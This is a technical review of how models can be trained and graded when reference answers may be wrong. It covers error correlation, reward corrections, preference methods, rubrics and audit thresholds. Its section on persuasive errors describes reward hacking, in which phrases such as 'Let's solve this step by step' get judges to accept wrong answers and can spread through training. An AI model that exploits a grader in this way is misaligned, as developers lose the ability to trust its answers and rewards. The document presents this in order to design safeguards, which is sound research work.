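If several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key may be wrong. This is less likely if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions that have a number as the answer, and 2% of the stored answers are wrong. If the models' mistakes are independent and spread evenly over 20 wrong answers, both models are right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on only 0.2%. When they agree with each other and disagree with the key, the models are right about 87% of the time:

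(0.02 × 0.64) / (0.02 × 0.64 + 0.98 × 0.002) = 0.87

Now suppose that half of each model's mistakes come from questions that mislead both models in the same way. The models are as accurate as before, but they give the same wrong answer on about 10% of questions. When they agree on an answer that differs from the key, they are right only about 13% of the time, so replacing the key with their answer would introduce far more errors than it removed.

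Real models share many mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier models acting as judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes. By the formula for averaging raters, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between their errors. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about as much information as 2.3 independent votes, so adding judges helps very little.

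Developers can measure how often the models give the same wrong answer on their own task, using a sample whose true answers come from blind review, and then use that rate in the calculation above. The sample should include hard questions and cases where all the models agree with the key, since an error shared by the models and the key would not appear among the disagreements.

Agreement is more convincing if the models reach the answer in different ways, such as by algebra and by running a program. It is less convincing if the question resembles a famous problem, because the models could all have memorized the same wrong answer, like the 48 in Anthropic's triangle problem. Changing the numbers in the question would help reveal memorization, since a model that is recalling an answer may still give the old one.

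A formal proof provides a more independent check, because a program verifies each step without using the models' judgments. But Gupta and Joshi point out that the program verifies only the formal statement, which may not match the original question. In one system that translated answers into formal statements before trying to prove them, 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. So a grader still has to check the translation, preferably without relying on the model that produced the answer.

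## Rewards that can credit an answer better than the reference

A reward for matching the reference label penalizes every deviation from it, even a correct one. The table lists the main alternatives and how each scores a correct deviation and a confident error.

| Reward design | What the grader needs | What a correct deviation earns | What a confident error earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the label | The label | A penalty | A penalty, unless the label has the same error |
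| Score only what people checked | A record of what they checked | Nothing, where nobody checked | Nothing, where nobody checked |
| Correct for known error rates | The grader's two error rates | The right reward on average, if grading errors are random | The right reward on average, if grading errors are random |
| Let the answer compete with the reference | A judge of quality | Full credit if the judge prefers it | Full credit if it fools the judge |
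| Check a list of criteria | The criteria and a judge | Credit for each criterion met | Credit for each criterion it seems to meet |
| Wait for an outcome or check a proof | The outcome, or a formal version of the question | Full credit, perhaps late | A penalty, unless the outcome is missing or the formal version is wrong |
| Waive tests that the human reference failed | The human's result on each test | No penalty | No penalty |
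| Tell the model how good the grader is | A description of the grader | Whatever the flawed grader gives | Whatever the flawed grader gives |

None of these designs helps with an answer the model never produces. In Rad and colleagues' theory, a solution that starts with zero probability keeps zero probability, however good the grader is.

### No penalty where nobody checked

In *LVIS*, Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019) set out to label COCO's photographs with more than 1,000 categories instead of 80. Checking every photograph for every category would have taken too long, but skipping some checks would have penalised detectors unfairly. For example, if annotators labelled a toy deer only as "toy", a detector that called it a deer would lose credit for a correct answer.

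They therefore gave each category two sets of photographs. In the positive set, annotators outlined every object of that category, and in the negative set, they confirmed that there were none. The scoring program evaluates deer detections only in the two deer sets, so reporting a deer in any other photograph has no effect on the score.

Annotators could not always outline every object, usually because there were so many. They flagged about 9% of the cases in the positive sets as incomplete. In those photographs, the program ignores extra detections but still checks whether the detector found the labelled objects.

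*The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) describes a similar rule, which does not penalize a model for predicting a class that nobody verified. The rule matters a great deal for that dataset because annotators verified an average of 7.4 out of 500 categories per image, or about 1.5%, according to *Sampling Techniques for Large-Scale Object Detection from Sparsely Annotated Objects* (2018).

A detector can't exploit the LVIS rule by reporting everything, because Gupta and colleagues keep secret which categories count in each test photograph. A detector that reported deer in every photograph would produce false positives in the photographs where deer count. If those photographs resemble the others, its score on them is a fair estimate of its overall performance.

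The rule gives no credit for finding an unlabelled object. It also can't help if annotators overlooked an object in a photograph they believed they had fully labelled, as they did with some of COCO's apples.

Training can be unfair even when the scoring rule is fair. *A Benchmark of Long-tailed Instance Segmentation with Noisy Labels* (2022) notes that training may treat LVIS's unlabelled objects as background. To prevent this, developers have to leave unverified categories out of the loss as well as the score. The model then learns what is not a deer, for example, only from photographs that people checked for deer, so it needs enough of those photographs.

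### Correcting for known error rates

Suppose a grader gives each answer a reward r̃ of 1 or 0, and a perfect grader would have given r. Let ρ₀ be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and ρ₁ the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. A wrong answer then earns ρ₀ on average, and a correct one earns 1 − ρ₁. One formula covers both cases:

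average r̃ = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) × r

Solving for r gives a corrected reward:

r̂ = (r̃ − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

The denominator is Youden's index, J. With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, an accepted answer earns 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one earns −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. The average rewards then match those from a perfect grader. A correct answer averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or about 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14, or about 0.

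Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive this correction for training with verifiable rewards. They also propose a second correction, which reweights the update and requires only the false-negative rate.

GRPO's standardization cancels the reward correction. The correction multiplies every reward in a group by 1/J and subtracts the same constant from each. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the multiplier. If the grader accepts two of eight rollouts, those two have an advantage of +1.73 and the other six have −0.58, with or without the correction.

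Using a different pair of rates for each question does not help, because GRPO standardizes the rewards for each question separately. The advantages change only if the rates differ between answers to the same question. *SetGRPO* (2026) reports an experiment in which shifting all the rewards in a group, or multiplying them by a positive number, had no systematic effect on the updates.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, also derive the cancellation and offer two ways to avoid it. One is to use Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. The other is to divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that a perfect grader's rewards would have had. They get this estimate by subtracting the variance due to grading errors from the variance of the corrected rewards.

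Neither method changes which rollouts in a group become more likely through training. With Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, or 1.43 in the example. This increases the weight of the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so weakening that penalty could have much the same effect.

El Mansouri and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO on school mathematics problems with the error rates from the example. The correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 69.4% to 71.2%, compared with 74.3% for error-free rewards. It raised Llama-3.2-1B's from 59.8% to 71.0%, above the 65.7% the model reached with error-free rewards. The researchers suggest the correction may act as regularization. Corrected rewards can't contain more information than error-free ones, so part of Llama's gain must have come from something else, such as the larger advantages or chance.

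They also tested GRPO with two existing reward models as graders. The middle column shows the correction that standardization cancels.

| Grader | No correction | Corrected rewards only | Corrected rewards and estimated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

By El Mansouri and colleagues' own argument, the first two columns describe the same training method, though they take the middle column as evidence that correcting the rewards alone is not enough. Those two columns differ by 3.7 points for the first grader, which suggests that accuracy varies considerably between runs. The full method's gains over no correction were smaller, at 2.7 and 2.8 points, so these runs are weak evidence that it improves GRPO.

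The correction may be more useful with PPO, which compares rewards with a learned estimate rather than with other rollouts for the same question. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) used PPO to train agents that operate a computer through its screen. A model judged from the final screenshot whether the agent had finished its task. The researchers set aside a third of their own tasks to measure this judge's error rates on each operating system. Success rates were on average 5.1 percentage points higher with corrected rewards than with the judge's raw verdicts.

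Even knowing the error rates exactly does not help with a wrong answer key, because the rates don't show which answers are wrong. *Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse* reports that in arithmetic experiments, systematic false negatives had similar effects to random errors, but systematic false positives did not.

### The reference as a competitor

Some methods train a model on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. Whether such a method can credit an answer that correctly deviates from the reference depends on its criterion for the better answer.

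Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, present SPIN, a method that always treats the reference as better than the model's own answer. The current model answers each question in its training set. A new version then learns to raise the probability of the reference and lower that of the model's answer, even if the model's answer was better. The process then repeats.

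Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this process stops only when the model gives each answer as often as the references do. They also give a formula for each round:

new probability ∝ old probability × (reference frequency / old probability)^(1/λ)

A larger λ means smaller steps. Suppose 60% of the references for one kind of question make the same mistake and the rest are right, while the model is right 90% of the time. With λ = 2, the probability that the model makes the mistake rises from 10% to 29%, then 44%, then 52%, so after three rounds it is wrong more often than right.

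SPIN worked well when the references were better than the model. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2. The references came from dialogues produced with OpenAI's models, although the paper describes them as human. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of references limits performance. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) points out that ordinary fine-tuning has the same limit, because its best solution also reproduces the distribution of the annotated answers.

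Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, let the reference lose. They collected three translations of each sentence: the human reference, one from GPT-4 and one from ALMA, the 13-billion-parameter model they wanted to improve. Two other models scored each translation against the original sentence without using the reference. The highest-scoring translation, w, became the preferred one, the lowest-scoring, l, became the rejected one, and the researchers discarded the third. With P for the probability that the model gives a translation, the loss is:

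loss = −ln σ(β ln P(w) − β ln P(l)) − ln P(w)

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The first term widens the gap between the two translations, and the second trains the model directly on the better one.

The human reference was preferred in only 17% to 27% of cases, depending on the language. *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation* (2024) describes another such dataset, in which ChatGPT produced most of the preferred translations and many human translations were rejected. For translation from English, Xu and colleagues' training raised ALMA's average score on one of the judging models from 82.7 to 85.7, above the human references' 83.5. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred translations slightly lowered ALMA's score.

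The same judging models chose the training data and scored the results, so the gain could have reflected their preferences. Xu and colleagues checked this in several ways. Training on one judge's preferences also raised the other judge's scores. Four bilingual people rated 400 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations without knowing which model had written them, and gave ALMA an average of 5.16 out of 6, up from 4.86 for its earlier version. This is good evidence that ALMA improved. But the raters didn't compare it with the human references, so the claim that it beat them depends on the judging models' scores.

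In one of the paper's own examples, the reference reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years". The CEP is Haiti's electoral council, and this was the fifth one formed under Martelly, who was president. The models wrote that Martelly had been selected for the council for the fifth time, and the researchers considered this better because it spelled out the abbreviation. But the reference was the original sentence, which the dataset's makers had translated into Chinese. The Chinese translator changed the meaning, and the models reproduced the error. A judge that sees only the Chinese sentence will prefer the false version.

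Experts can also compare a model's work directly with another expert's. In OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, professionals from 44 occupations do this without knowing which work is the model's. At release, they rated the best model's work at least as good as the human expert's in just under half of the tasks. In December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2. If developers used such verdicts as rewards, a model could earn full credit for work better than the reference, but each verdict takes an expert's time.

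### Criteria in place of a model answer

A list of criteria lets a grader accept many different answers. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations for which 262 physicians wrote criteria, such as recommending emergency care when symptoms warrant it. A model checks the answer against each criterion and adds up the points. Some criteria subtract points for harmful or false statements. When physicians tried to improve on answers from OpenAI's models of April 2025, their versions scored no higher on average.

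A correct answer earns full credit here if it meets the criteria, even if it barely resembles what a physician would have written. But the criteria are themselves reference labels, so if a physician makes an outdated treatment a criterion, a model that recommends a better one loses points.

The judge can also be wrong about whether an answer meets a criterion. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied this with short programming problems, treating each of three unit tests as a criterion. They trained the language model Qwen3 8B with rewards from the real tests or from a model that guessed whether each test would pass. They then scored the trained models with the real tests.

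| Source of the reward | Best score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.487 |
| Model with 4 billion parameters | 0.704 |
| Model with 30 billion parameters | 0.871 |
| Real tests | 0.900 |

The larger judge produced 93% of the improvement that the real tests did, and the smaller one produced about half. Each result comes from a single run.

Plesner and colleagues also added random errors to the real test results. Reversing all results for 10% of the groups of rollouts had little effect, with the best score averaging 0.891, but reversing 10% of the individual results lowered it to 0.854. When a whole group's results are reversed, its advantages change sign but keep their size, so on average the update keeps its direction and shrinks to 80% of its normal size (90% − 10%). Reversing individual results changes which rollouts score higher than others in their group.

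That tolerance does not extend to a faulty criterion, because it gives the wrong result every time. Plesner and colleagues instead sampled new errors each time the model saw a problem, so later passes could undo the damage.

### Outcomes and formal proofs

For predictions, developers can often base the reward on what happened later. Suppose a model gives an event probability p and receives a reward of 1 − (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is 0.8, a forecast of 0.8 receives 0.84 on average, a forecast of 0.5 receives 0.75, and an overconfident forecast of 0.99 receives 0.80. The model gets the highest average reward by reporting the true probability, even if every human forecaster would have said 0.5.

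Verification bias affects these rewards too, since a cancer that only the model suspects may never enter the records. Developers should therefore treat a missing outcome as unknown rather than as "no".

In mathematics, a program can check a formal proof without using the answer key. Suppose the key lists a triangle's area as 48 and the model answers 24. If the model formally proves that the area is 24, it earns full reward, and the proof shows that the key is wrong. A wrong answer earns no reward, however confident the model is, because a false statement has no valid proof.

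The formal statement must still match the question. A model that writes both the statement and the proof could earn a reward for proving something easier, so a person or a separate model should write the statement before the model answers. Developers should also avoid penalizing an answer just because the model failed to prove it, since true statements can be hard to prove.

### Waiving a penalty when the reference also fails

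NAVSIM, a benchmark for self-driving software, scores a planned path on several tests, such as keeping to the lane and avoiding collisions. A good driver sometimes has to break a rule, for example by leaving the lane to pass an obstacle, so NAVSIM waives any test that the human driver failed in the same scene.

In *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied training labels made with this rule. The labels rate 16,384 possible paths in each scene. If the human driver failed a test, the program marked all 16,384 paths as passing it, including paths that left the lane for no good reason.

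The rule erased a distinction between good and bad paths in 11,237 of 103,288 training scenes, or 10.9%. Most of these cases involved lane keeping. In the typical scene where the program waived the lane-keeping test, 14,391 of the paths had failed it.

A model trained on these labels was much worse at recognizing lane-keeping failures in such scenes. Its median AUC on new scenes of this kind was 0.71, compared with 0.98 on new scenes where the test still applied and a similar number of paths failed it.

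Guo and colleagues then trained the model for 300 more steps with the original test results restored. In the scenes where the human had failed a test, lane-keeping scores rose by 2.5 to 3.5 points more than with the published labels. But the model's plans became less consistent from one moment to the next, and its overall score did not clearly change. The original test results are not ideal, since they penalize drivers who leave the lane for a good reason.

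They also tried leaving the waived tests out of the loss. This made a consistent difference to lane keeping over all scenes, but no clear difference in the scenes with waived tests. The experiment does not show which option is best, but leaving a test out at least avoids teaching the model that every path passes.

### Telling the model how good the grader is

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* keeps the flawed reward but describes the grader to the model. In one of its two small experiments, the model had to accept or reject a proposed answer to an addition problem. During training, rejecting a wrong answer earned 1, and accepting it earned s, a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that represented how easily the grader was swayed. The prompt included a label giving the value of s.

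The model needed the label to tell which response would earn more, and with it could learn to reject wrong answers when s was low. In tests with a label of zero, meaning a grader that could not be swayed at all, its rate of wrongly accepting answers averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for ordinary training. The result was unreliable because three of the nine runs failed to learn the distinction.

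In the other experiment, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. Another model rated 64.8% of the responses as even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. But the model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels only reduced the harm done by the slanted data.

In the addition experiment, honesty was the better choice for about half the range of s. The model only had to extend a pattern already in its rewards. The experiment does not test the case where all graders make the same mistake.

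### Persuasive errors and self-confirmation

A model can exploit any reward that can credit a deviation from the reference. El Mansouri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues in which phrases such as "Let's solve this step by step" led model judges to accept wrong solutions. El Mansouri and colleagues also tested reward models, one of which accepted 53% of wrong programs.

A rare trick that fools the grader can come to dominate a model's answers during training, even if the grader is accurate at first. Suppose half of the model's answers are correct, and the grader accepts 90% of the correct answers. It also accepts 5% of ordinary wrong answers and every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase, which appears in 1% of all answers.

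| Type of answer | Share of answers | Grader accepts | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 90% | +0.83 |
| Ordinary error | 49% | 5% | −0.87 |
| Error with the phrase | 1% | 100% | +1.03 |

The grader's overall false-positive rate is only 7%, and J is 0.83. But errors with the phrase have the highest advantage, so their share grows faster than that of correct answers. Once nearly all errors contain the phrase, the false-positive rate approaches 100% and J falls to −0.10. Measuring the error rates once, before training, would not reveal this. Rad and colleagues note that both rates can drift as the model and its grader change.

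A model can be rewarded for its own mistakes without learning any trick to fool the reward. In the majority-vote runs that collapsed, the model's common mistakes became the standard for correct answers, and the average reward could keep rising while the rewards became less accurate. The auxiliary confidence loss carries a similar risk.

Three safeguards limit the damage. The first is a set of held-out questions with blindly adjudicated answers. At regular intervals, the current model answers the questions, and developers compare the grader's verdicts with the adjudicated answers. The model must answer them afresh each time, because its old answers would not contain tricks it has learned since. With 200 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 7% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so a rise to 20% would be obvious.

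The held-out errors should come from the model itself, because inserted errors may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated their error rates partly by changing numbers in correct solutions and adding bugs to correct programs, and CriticGPT was also tested on inserted bugs.

The second safeguard is to audit a fixed, random share of the deviations that the grader credits. If developers expect 85% of them to be correct, an audit of 100 should find about 15 errors, and finding 30 would be a clear warning. Developers should set the audit rate in advance and not let the grader choose the cases, since it may be most confident where it is wrong. They should also check the auditors. Gupta and colleagues mixed cases with known answers into their LVIS annotators' work to measure each person's reliability.

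The third is a cap on how many labels can change in each round, which matters most for methods that rewrite the answer key, such as Yang and colleagues' online label refinement. Suppose 300 of 10,000 labels are wrong and the cap is 200 changes. If 80% of the changes correct a wrong label and the rest make a right label wrong, the number of wrong labels falls to 300 − 160 + 40 = 180. If the grader has become unreliable and only 20% of the changes are corrections, the number rises to 300 − 40 + 160 = 420, but the developer can find and reverse the bad changes before the next round.

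### When to credit, ignore or penalize a deviation

A developer can choose between the three responses by estimating v, the probability that a deviation is correct. Ignoring a deviation has a value of 0. Suppose crediting a correct deviation is worth 1, and crediting an error costs 4, because the model may learn to repeat it. Crediting is then worthwhile if:

v − 4(1 − v) > 0, or v > 80%

Suppose also that penalizing an error is worth 1, and penalizing a correct deviation costs 9, because correct deviations are rare and hard to replace. Penalizing is then worthwhile if:

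(1 − v) − 9v > 0, or v < 10%

Between 10% and 80%, the developer should ignore the deviation. How heavily to weigh each kind of mistake is a matter of judgment, and a developer who worries more about persuasive errors would set the upper threshold higher.

An estimate of v starts with the share of similar deviations that a blind review found correct, and is then updated with the evidence for the particular case. The table uses the reviewer from the earlier examples, whose acceptance multiplies the odds that a deviation is correct by 9 and whose rejection divides them by 9. It covers ordinary deviations, 2% of which are correct, and a group like the confident COCO detections, about 38% of which are correct.

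| Share correct before review | Evidence | v | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 2% | Penalize |
| 2% | One reviewer accepts | 16% | Ignore |
| 2% | Two independent reviewers accept | 62% | Ignore |
| 2% | Three independent reviewers accept | 94% | Credit |
| 38% | None | 38% | Ignore |
| 38% | One reviewer accepts | 85% | Credit |
| 38% | One reviewer rejects | 6% | Penalize |

The usual penalty is therefore right for most deviations from the reference when few of them are correct. It does the most harm in groups where the model is often right, so developers should spend their reviewing time there.

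Ignoring a deviation means removing it from the advantage calculation rather than giving it a reward of 0. Suppose a programming task has eight rollouts, of which four pass, two clearly fail and two are uncertain. If the uncertain ones earn 0, each has an advantage of −1, the same as a clear failure. If the developer removes them before computing the mean and standard deviation, each success has an advantage of +0.71, each failure has −1.41, and the uncertain ones have no effect.

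A question with only one right answer needs a stricter rule. If a deviation has a 62% chance of being correct, the key has at most a 38% chance. Rewarding rollouts that match the key would still push the model away from the answer that is probably right, so the developer should set the question aside until someone determines the right answer. If a later audit finds that fewer than 80% of the credited deviations in a group were correct, the developer should ignore that group's deviations, rather than credit them, until the grader improves.
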